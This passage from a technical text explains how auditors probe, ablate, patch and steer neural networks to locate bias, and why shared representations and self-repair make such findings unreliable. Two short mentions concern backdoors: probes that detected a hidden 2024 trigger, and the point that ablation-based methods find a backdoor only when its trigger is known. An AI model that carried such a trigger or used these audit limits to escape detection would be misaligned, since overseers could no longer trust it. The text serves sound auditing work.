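| Logit lens | Activations from partway through the network | The prediction the network would make if it stopped there | The information is present in a form the output stage can read |
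| Direct contribution | What one component adds to the residual stream | Its share of the final score | The component pushes the output this way directly |
| Gradient attribution | Two prompts and the network's gradients | An estimated effect for every component | The component may be used, pending a real intervention |
| Ablation | A prompt and a neutral value for one component | The change in the output | The network uses what the component normally supplies |
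| Activation patching | Two prompts that differ in one respect | The change in the output when one activation is swapped | The network uses the component's information about that difference |
| Steering | A direction that stands for a concept, and a strength | The change in the output as the strength varies | The output depends on that direction |

Most of these tools measure effects on logits, the raw scores that a language model gives each possible next token and then converts into probabilities. If the logit for "he" exceeds the logit for "she" by d, the odds of "he" over "she" are e^d to 1.

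### Probes and the logit lens

To build a probe, the auditor runs the network on labelled text, such as sentences about men and sentences about women, and records the activations at one layer. The auditor then trains a small classifier to recover the labels from those activations. If the classifier gets 95% of new sentences right where guessing would get 50%, the layer contains information about sex. The classifiers that detected the 2024 trigger in the backdoored models described earlier were probes.

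*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to be cautious about probes. The information a probe finds may be there by coincidence, without the network using it, and it is hard to separate what the probe learned from what the network had already learned. An auditor can check for the second problem by giving each word a random label and training the same probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, it is powerful enough to learn the task by itself.

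The logit lens needs no training because it multiplies activations from an earlier layer by the same fixed table of weights that the model uses in its last step to produce logits. An auditor can also apply it to the output of a single head. *VISIT* (2023) does this for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads' outputs rank "Mary" among the most probable tokens, while others give it a very low probability. A result with no relevant tokens is less informative, since an early layer may encode the answer in a form that the final table doesn't convert into the right token.

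### Two heads that cancel

The residual stream is a sum, so an auditor can also split the final score into one term for each component. Lightly simplified, component c contributes

contribution of c = (u_he − u_she) · o_c ÷ s

to the difference between the logits for "he" and "she". Here o_c is what the component adds to the stream at the last token, u_he and u_she are the entries for the two words in the final table, and s is the factor by which the network rescales the total.

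Suppose an auditor does this for a prompt about an engineer. The figures are invented.

| Part of the network | Contribution to "he" minus "she" |
|---|---|
| First head | +1.5 |
| Second head | −1.3 |
| Everything else | +0.1 |
| Total | +0.3 |

The difference at the output is 0.3, or odds of about 1.35 to 1 in favour of "he". Few auditors would worry about that. But when the second head is inactive, the difference is 1.6 and the odds are about 5 to 1. The second head might respond only to certain wordings, or a developer might weaken it by training the model further or remove it to save computing power. This is the same cancelling pattern as in the earlier hiring pipeline, but inside one network. The logit lens could reveal it too. If the first head is in layer 9, the second is in layer 10 and all other contributions come from earlier layers, the lens shows a difference of 1.6 after layer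 9 and 0.3 after layer 10.

Real networks contain such heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, and identified 26 heads that are mainly responsible. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and two "negative name movers" make the same name less likely. The researchers speculate that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident, which would limit the penalty in training when it is wrong.

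A head's direct contribution leaves out its effects through later layers. The rescaling factor s also depends on the total, so removing one head slightly changes every other head's share. A head can also contribute a lot without being needed, because other parts of the network may compensate when it is removed. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes this limitation in its own method of tracing contributions.

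### What the heads of CLIP contribute

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the output of CLIP's image encoder into parts, including the contribution of each attention head. CLIP represents images and text in one space, so they could describe each head's contribution in words. For each head, an algorithm searched 3,498 short descriptions for the one that accounted for the most variation in the head's output across many images, subtracted that part, and repeated the search on what was left.

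Some heads specialised. One head's top descriptions all described shapes, such as "an isosceles triangle", while others dealt with colours, numbers of objects or places. Other heads had no clear role. The researchers then replaced the output of each head in the last four layers with its best approximation from 60 descriptions, and replaced everything else with averages. The encoder still classified 72.8% of a standard set of photographs correctly, down from 75.3%.

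The researchers used the heads' roles to repair a known fault in CLIP, which often mistakes a waterbird for a landbird when the background is land, and a landbird for a waterbird when the background is water. They replaced the direct contributions of the heads associated with location with their averages, then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. For comparison, they did the same to ten random heads, five times, and kept the best result.

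| Version of CLIP | Accuracy before | Change with best of five random sets (points) | Change with location heads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | +6.7 | +11.9 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | +10.0 | +25.2 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | −0.2 | +6.1 |

The middle row shows the result usually quoted, a gain of 25 percentage points. But the best of five random sets gained 10 points in that model, and in ViT-B-16 the best random set gained more than half as much as the location heads did. Using the best random set makes this a strict control, and the location heads still produced a larger gain in all three models.

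Later work applied the method to social bias, with smaller effects. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports that ablating four heads lowered a measure of gender bias by only 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362, while ablating random heads from the same layers changed nothing. It found no such heads for age bias, and ablating the ones that seemed responsible slightly increased it in one class of images. Another obstacle, described in *Pruning the Paradox* (2025), is that the heads most important to CLIP's performance also contribute most to its social bias. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) analyses pairs of one neuron and one head instead of whole heads, because a single head often encodes several concepts.

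### Estimating many effects at once

Direct contributions leave out indirect effects, and measuring those by intervention takes at least one run of the network for each component. That is easy for 144 heads and slow for millions of neurons. Gradient attribution estimates every effect from a few runs. The auditor takes two prompts, such as "The nurse said that" and "The man said that", and computes

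estimated effect = gradient × (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first)

for each component, where the gradient is that of the logit difference.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant between the two activations. If a component's effect has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even though swapping the activation would change the answer. Integrated gradients, a variant of this method, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares such methods by how much of a model's performance the top-ranked components preserve. On grammar tasks, a simple gradient method and integrated gradients both scored between 1.1 and 1.3. On four arithmetic tasks, the simple method scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20.

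An auditor should therefore use gradient scores to shortlist components for testing. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses gradients to choose 256 neurons, then intervenes on them to measure their effects.

### Ablation and the heads that take over

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with a neutral value, which is hard to choose. Later layers may have come to rely on the component's average output, so zero may not be neutral. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results. They instead used an average over similar sentences with unrelated names, which removes the information about who did what but keeps the grammar.

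The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the finding. Suppose the second head in the invented example subtracts 1.3 on this prompt and 1.0 on the average prompt. Setting the head to zero removes its whole effect and raises the difference from 0.3 to 1.6. Setting it to its average removes only what it does differently on this prompt and raises the difference to 0.6, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. An auditor who wants to know what would happen if a developer deleted the head needs zero ablation.

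Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, "backup" heads that normally play no part in the task began copying the name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites research in which such backups made up for about 70% of the loss. In the invented example, removing the first head should lower the difference by 1.5, but with backups of that strength it would fall by only 0.45, and an auditor relying on ablation alone would underestimate the head's normal contribution.

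### Predicting the effect of removing components

Because of such interactions, the effects of single ablations may not add up. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, therefore ablate many components together and work backwards. Their method, COAR, has two steps:

1. Ablate a random 5% or 10% of the components, record how strongly the network favours the correct answer on a given input, and repeat this with tens of thousands of random sets.
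2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the result from the list of components left intact.

The prediction for an input is

output ≈ b + the sum of w_c over every component c left intact

where b is a constant and w_c is the component's estimated contribution to that input's result.

The researchers tested the method on sets of components that were not used to fit the regression. In an image classifier with 22,720 filters, its predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the true results, while ablating filters one at a time and adding up the effects gave a correlation of 0.34. A correlation of 0.65 means that the method's simple sum of estimated effects accounts for about 42% of the variation. Shah and colleagues caution that ablation puts the network into an unusual state rather than truly removing a component, and COAR predicts how the network behaves in that state.

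The predictions were accurate enough to guide repairs. Ablating eight filters lowered the classifier's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on images in which a blue square often marked aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%, and ablating 25 filters brought it back to 84%. However, they found those filters using ten pairs of images with and without the square. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't make such pairs, so the method can only locate a backdoor whose trigger is already known.

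*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats this kind of linear approximation as one of three families of component attribution, alongside interventions and gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* also learns its scores, and covers attention heads, neurons and sparse autoencoder features. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the idea to the prompt. Attention weights alone are often unreliable explanations, so its method learns to predict from them how a language model's answer would change if particular earlier words were removed.

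### Activation patching

Ablation disturbs everything a component does. Patching is more selective, because it replaces the component's activation with the one it would have on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect.
2. Run the network on the source prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the destination prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
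4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the answer for the source prompt.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

If D is the logit difference, the usual measure, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define it, is

patching effect = (D_patched − D_destination) ÷ (D_source − D_destination)

A value of 0 means the swap left the output unchanged, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to its value on the other prompt. In an example from Vig and colleagues, a model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", and 31.5% and 2.4% after "The man said that". The logit differences ("he" minus "she") are about −2.0 and 2.6. If patching one head's output from the second prompt into the first raised the difference to −0.2 (an invented figure), the effect would be 1.8 ÷ 4.6, or 0.39.

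The direction of a swap affects which components it finds. Suppose a network outputs "he" only if two heads both signal a man. Patching either head from the "man" run into the "nurse" run changes nothing, because the other head still signals a nurse. Patching either head from the "nurse" run into the "man" run breaks the behaviour, so this direction finds both heads. If a signal from either head is enough, only the first direction finds them. An auditor should patch in both directions, because putting the behaviour in tests whether a component is sufficient for it, and taking the behaviour out tests whether the component is necessary.

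The unit of measurement can also affect which heads an auditor notices. The second head in the invented example lowers the probability of "he", relative to "she", from 83% to 57%. If the logit difference had started at 5 instead of 1.6, the same head would have lowered the probability from 99.3% to 97.6%, and an auditor looking at probabilities would probably have missed it. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences partly for this reason. They also found that the choice of second prompt can change which heads look important. When they patched one head at a time on the task with Mary and John and scored the results by probability or logit difference, they never found more than one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had found all three by patching only the direct path from each head to the output.

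### How Vig and colleagues traced gender bias

Vig and colleagues brought this kind of experiment to gender bias in language models in 2020, borrowing from the statistics of medicine. A drug may act on a disease directly, and also indirectly, by causing headaches for which patients take aspirin. Mediation analysis separates the two routes. In a language model the treatment is a change of wording from "nurse" to "man", and a head or neuron plays the part of the aspirin. If y is the probability of the anti-stereotypical answer divided by that of the stereotypical one, then

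indirect effect = y(nurse prompt, component set as for "man") ÷ y(nurse prompt) − 1

averaged over many prompts. For the direct effect, the researchers changed the prompt and held the component at its old value.

Researchers studied attention heads using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and patched the heads' attention. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the first six chosen came from layers 4 and 5. A network with random weights showed no such concentration. Among neurons, the strongest effects came from the word embeddings and the first layer.

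The figure of 10 heads is easy to misread because the total they match is a net effect, which many of the other heads reduced. In the invented example, one head alone supplies five times the total. An auditor who reported only the top heads would omit the ones that currently reduce the bias.

Wang and colleagues extended this work to paths between components. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) looks for the heads and neurons behind stereotypes in GPT-2 small and the more recent Llama 3.2. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) ranks heads by their sensitivity to gender, then tries to repair the bias by removing only a small part of each head's output, since the rest may be useful. Treating 20 heads reduced the bias in all four models tested and raised their errors in predicting ordinary text by at most 7.2%.

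*It's How You Ask* (2026) combines probes with patching to study how models respond to wording associated with women or with men. Probes detected the style of wording from layer 1 and did best at layer 5, and patching over 1,034 pairs of prompts had its largest effects in the same early layers. This agreement is good evidence that the model uses the information the probes detected, but it does not show that the early layers determine the answer, because patching an early layer also changes the input to every later layer.

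### Steering and a white-box audit

Steering pushes the network's activations along a direction that stands for a concept. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, built a complete audit around it:

1. Describe the setting, for example a bank that uses a language model to rate loan applicants.
2. State a requirement, such as that an applicant's gender must not affect the rating.
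3. Write test cases, with explicit mentions of gender removed.
4. Extract a direction for gender from a separate set of texts, using the model's own predictions to judge how masculine or feminine each text is.
5. Steer the model along that direction while it rates the applicants.
6. Measure how much the ratings change, and compare the result with a threshold.

In step 5, the audit replaces each activation h at one layer with

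h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h already lies from a neutral point along that direction. Subtracting ρv̂ therefore removes any gender the model has inferred. The vector v is the same direction scaled to suit the model, and λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The sensitivity score is the slope of the line that best fits the model's answers against λ.

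The researchers audited models with 7 or 8 billion weights on four simulated tasks: criminal verdicts, credit ratings, university admissions and medical questions. They also ran black-box tests, which changed the gender or race in the prompt. Both steering and the black-box tests found little bias in admissions and medicine, which suggests that steering doesn't indicate bias in every task. The two methods gave different results for credit. Scores in this table are in percentage points, and a negative score means that the model predicts bad credit less often for women.

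| Model | Gender stated in the prompt | Strongly gendered first names | Steering, two different vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11, −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36, −0.93 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66, −2.15 |

All the scores for a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, lay between −0.9 and −1.8.

The column for first names is the most important evidence in the paper. Steering alone shows only that the output would change if something moved the activations along this direction, and perhaps no real applicant's file ever does. Names that belong almost only to men or only to women produced a bias in the same direction as steering, and of a similar size for Llama, whereas stating the gender outright had produced almost none. With more ambiguous names included, Llama's score shrank to between −0.5 and −1.3. Steering changed the influence of credit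 history, savings and other legitimate factors by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07.

The results for criminal verdicts are harder to interpret. The only evidence in each case was a sentence the defendant had spoken, in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, changing the dialect to African American English raised the conviction rate by 2.9 points. Steering the model towards the direction for Black speakers gave a score of 19.7, and a second steering vector, from texts in which people wrote as themselves or as someone of another race, gave a score of 4.6. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often. Perhaps models learn to be careful when a prompt mentions race.

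Both vectors pointed the same way for this model and never clearly disagreed on this task, which Cyberey and colleagues count in favour of steering. The sizes still differ by a factor of four. A score is a change per unit of λ, so it depends on how the researchers scaled the vector, and 19.7 does not mean a gap of 19.7 points between real defendants. The audit supports the claim that the model's verdicts depend on something it associates with race, but an auditor would need realistic inputs to estimate how many people this would affect.

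The method also assumes that a single direction captures the concept, which is not true of every concept. Pushing along a direction can also take effect through pathways that are normally dormant. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes this "interpretability illusion" in its account of earlier research. Shared representations make it even harder to tell what an intervention has changed.

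### Checks before reporting a finding

An auditor who has found four suspicious heads should also ablate several random sets of four. The random heads should come from the same layers as the suspicious ones, because some layers matter more than others whatever the task. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* uses five layer-matched random sets for each finding. *MechRL* (2026) also requires that removing the suspected components from the full network destroy the behaviour.

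Outperforming random components is an easy test, however. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) scores rankings of components by how much of a model's confidence the top-ranked ones restore, minus how much remains without them. On one task with Llama-3.1-8B, a random ranking scored 7.8, while ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.8. A more sophisticated method should therefore also have to outperform simple rankings like this one.

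A finding should also survive a change of ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) measured how well the heads Wang and colleagues had identified perform the task when everything else is ablated. Replacing the rest of the network's activations with those from random other sentences gave consistently lower scores than replacing them with averages, and some choices would have given scores above 100% or below 0%. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), however, reports no difference between zero and mean ablation for the heads it corrected. Where methods disagree, the auditor should report the range and say which method matches the change a developer might really make.

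Finally, the auditor needs fresh inputs, because a search through many components will turn up some by luck. Suppose none of 144 heads has any real effect, and each measurement is typically off by about 0.1 by chance. The largest measured effect will still be about 0.26 on average, but that head's measured effect on new prompts will average zero. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) warns that many findings about the insides of networks rest on small sets of examples, and calls for statistical methods that account for the screening of thousands of neurons. An auditor who keeps refining a hypothesis as results come in also needs error margins that remain valid whenever the auditor decides to stop, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* proposes such margins.

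The fresh inputs should differ in kind as well as in wording, since Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching gives no evidence about prompts unlike the ones tested. Shah and colleagues, for example, used photographs with digitally added words to find the parts of CLIP that make it misidentify a household object when a misleading word is stuck on it. Ablating those parts raised accuracy from 51% to 89% on the photographs with digitally added words, and from 54% to 86% on photographs of objects with real labels attached.

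## Why shared representations obstruct the inspection of parts

Auditors use ablation, patching and steering to change one part of a network, then attribute the result to that part. This attribution becomes less reliable the more the parts share representations. A change aimed at one feature can alter others, and the rest of the network can compensate for whatever the auditor removed.

### Superposition and interference

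Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave what has become the standard account of how features share a space. They treat an activation as a sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and wᵢ is its direction. To read feature i back, a later layer or an auditor's probe can take the dot product of h with wᵢ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

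wᵢ · h = xᵢ + the sum of xⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) over every other feature j

The first term is the correct answer and the rest is interference. Interference disappears if all the directions are at right angles, but a space with m dimensions has room for only m such directions. A network in superposition stores more than m features, so some of their directions must overlap.

In the smallest interesting case, three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two directions is −0.5.

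| Features active at strength 1 | Read-out of first | Read-out of second | Read-out of third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the first and second read-outs are both 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The third is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, although the third feature is absent. In the top row, a network can recover the single feature exactly by setting negative read-outs to zero, as many artificial neurons do. In the middle row, the same rule finds the right two features, but at half their strength. In the bottom row, the three directions add up to zero, so the activation is the same as if no feature were active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can tell whether all three features are active or none are.

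Such errors do little harm to a network's overall performance when features are rare. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.03%. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% they represented all five, in a pentagon. Rarity also makes the errors harder for an auditor to find, because a random test set will contain few inputs on which features coincide, even though one group of users may produce such inputs constantly.

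Interference can also make ablation misleading. Suppose the first direction stands for an applicant's sex and the second for years of experience, and an auditor deletes the first direction to see whether a model's ratings depend on sex. For a file where only experience is active, h = w₂. Deleting its component along w₁ leaves w₂ + 0.5w₁, and the read-out for experience falls from 1 to 0.75. If the rating drops as a result, it will look like evidence of discrimination, even though the file didn't encode sex.

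Overlaps in a large network can be far smaller. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for the largest overlap among d features in m dimensions:

largest overlap ≥ √((d − m) ÷ (m(d − 1)))

With 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, two features typically overlap by about 0.015, which hardly matters for one pair. But if 100 other features are active at strength 1, with overlaps of that size and random sign, their combined interference with a given feature is typically about 0.15.

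Linear probes can also miss information that the network can read. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in a single dimension, as h = x₁ − x₂. The best linear probe explains only half the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately explains nearly all of it once the features are rare.

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and some of that doubt remains. Researchers often cite neurons that respond to several unrelated things as a sign of superposition, but Shi and colleagues note that features at right angles to each other produce the same pattern if they don't line up with the neurons. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Some overlap also carries information, which an auditor would delete by removing the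 overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) suggests that a model may keep the days of the week in one shared subspace because it uses the relationships between them, such as their order.

### A correct read-out and a planner that doesn't use it

Some networks share representations on a larger scale, with one trunk that feeds several output heads (small networks at the end of the trunk, unrelated to attention heads). In a driving network, for example, the trunk might process camera images, while a perception head marks pedestrians on a screen and a planner head controls the steering and brakes. Even if the perception head finds 99% of the pedestrians in a test set, that result doesn't show whether the planner head uses information about them.

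Suppose, though, that 95% of the pedestrians in the training data were on marked crossings, and that the planner learned to brake for the markings. On test data with the same mix, the car brakes for 95% of pedestrians and the screen shows 99% of them, so both results appear to measure the same skill. On a road without markings, the screen still shows the pedestrian but the car doesn't slow down, because the two heads read from the same trunk along different directions.

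Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable layers with random weights already make every combination of the form "A and B are both present" readable. A probe can therefore find a feature that training did not put there. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tests whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing, by pushing activations along the direction a probe reads. It reports null results, and argues that if even so direct a push has no effect, anyone who claims control over the model needs to justify that claim.

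The auditor of the driving network could try the same push, adding one unit of "pedestrian" to the trunk and checking whether the car brakes. Superposition makes the result hard to interpret. If the directions for pedestrians and crossings overlap by 0.3, the push also adds 0.3 units of "crossing", and the car may brake slightly because of that instead. An end-to-end test that puts pedestrians where there are no markings is better in this case. The auditor has to think of that test first, and comparing what the two heads respond to can suggest it.

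Repairs also affect other components through the trunk. If the developer retrains the trunk to improve perception, the planner receives inputs it was never trained on, much as the denoiser did when researchers corrected only the text encoder.

### Compensation after an ablation

The backup heads that take over in GPT-2 small when researchers remove its name movers are part of a wider pattern. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ablated the layers of a language model with 7 billion weights, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts, and measured how each layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer changed. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer could increase its contribution, and late feed-forward layers that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less. Around the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for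 about 70% of the lost contribution, the share assumed in the earlier example of a head with backups. The researchers who found the backup heads had suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off. But the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause of this compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, in several families of model. They define

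self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream and needs no compensating component. A head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream larger. Without that head, the network divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. In a hypothetical case, the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which rescaling raises by 2% to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21, less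 than half of the 0.5 the auditor expected. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

Two papers from 2026 explain the remaining repair differently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to dormant backup heads. Removing GPT-2 small's three name movers lowers the margin between the right name and the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight known backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in tests of the intact network. Their method measures the effect of ablating each head, first with the name movers present and then with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect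 grows. It scored 0.941 at finding the backups, where 0.5 is guessing, while the best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665. However, it requires the auditor to know the main heads already. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were active all along. Instead of deleting a neuron's signal, they vary it by degrees. Their λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it carries no information about the answer, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. In that range, the contribution of a later part r is roughly

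contribution = own + γλ

with the same γ throughout. If γ is negative, the part is a counterweight, which opposes the signal in normal use and stops opposing it as the signal fades. Say that own is 0.4 and γ is −1. The part contributes −0.6 in the intact network and 0.4 after the ablation. An ablation study would report a backup that came to the rescue with a full unit, although nothing about the part had changed.

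Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small were also counterweights. If they are right, an auditor can find most compensating parts in advance by making small changes to the signal, without deleting anything. But they chose the directions because the weights linked them to words about truth and falsehood. The proportion of counterweights elsewhere could be quite different, and some backups may really be dormant.

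### Locating a fault and repairing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where a fact seems to be stored, such as layer 15, is the best place to change it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and located 652 facts by causal tracing, a form of patching. Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject of a sentence until the model loses the fact, then restores the original activations around one layer and measures how much of the lost probability returns. In one of their examples, noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" as the home of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer brought it back to 0.6, that layer would score 0.65.

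They then edited the facts at various layers with an established method, ROME, and compared each edit's success with the tracing score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, facts that tracing located there were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13).

These edits scored above 96% on average at every layer but the last, which may have left little variation to predict. But the result also held across four editing methods and five versions of the task. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to. Because information accumulates in the residual stream, an edit at one layer can override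 what the others contribute.

Hase and colleagues tested short English statements on two fairly small models, and later results are more varied. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that most facts share the same best layer for editing, which fits the earlier finding. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models of a different design, which generate text by filling in blanks. The correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. These figures compare averages for whole layers, so even 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who compared individual facts.

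*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studied mathematical solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything else correctly. In five models with 14 to 72 billion weights, the wrong sign usually emerged in the last quarter of the network. Subtracting a "sign" direction from the residual stream flipped between 4% and 93% of the errors, depending on the model and task. In Llama-3.3-70B it flipped 13 of 14 errors in integration by parts, but in Phi-4 it flipped almost none, even though the location was just as clear. Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly in about 15 layers, and its median margin for the chosen sign was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to 1.

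A small trial may show an auditor whether a repair at a given location will work, but the location alone does not. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that a fact's apparent location in the model added little to forecasts of steering outcomes, and that the response to weak steering was the best predictor of the response to stronger steering.

### Effects that patching creates

Patching a single direction can produce an effect that the network never produces in ordinary use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, demonstrates this with a network of three neurons, described here with numbers added. The first neuron copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output with weight 2 but is always zero. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. The output therefore equals the input and comes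 entirely from the third neuron.

An auditor runs the network on the inputs 1 and 5, which give activations of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The auditor then patches from the second run into the first along the direction midway between the first two neurons. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference in that direction is (2, 2, 0).

| Patch applied to the run on input 1 | Activations | Output |
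|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction midway between first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second neurons entirely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The patch in the third row works perfectly because it uses the first neuron's information to switch on the second neuron, which is otherwise dormant. This makes the direction seem to carry the input to the output when it does not. Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The auditor can remove the part of the direction that has no path to the output and patch again. Here that leaves only the second neuron, which is zero in both runs, so the effect vanishes. The auditor can also check how much the activations vary in ordinary use along the part that does have a path to the output.

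According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), Wu and colleagues disputed in a 2024 reply that a dormant pathway explains a case Makelov and colleagues had reported. Tanyel and Ayvaz ask how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state, as in the last two rows of the table. They answer that if an auditor splits a state into parts at right angles, the effects of the parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only when the rest has the opposite effect. In the example, the midway direction raises the output by 4. The direction at right angles to it, among the first two neurons, adds (2, −2, 0) and lowers the output by 4. The total is zero, the same as the effect of patching both neurons entirely.

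This matters most for methods that learn which direction to patch. Distributed alignment search trains a direction until swapping it produces the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on the sentiment of film reviews, in the last state before the output. In six small models, swapping the learned direction moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess across their experiments. These results don't settle the argument over dormant pathways, but they show that a larger effect doesn't prove a better explanation. An auditor can guard against this error with little extra work by reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside that of any learned direction.

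### More than one explanation can fit

Sometimes an auditor wants to establish the whole procedure a model follows. For example, a hiring model might first check whether applicants meet the minimum requirements and then rank those who do. To test this hypothesis, researchers look for a mapping between the network's activations and the steps of the proposed algorithm. They run the model on two inputs, swap the activations that correspond to one step, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

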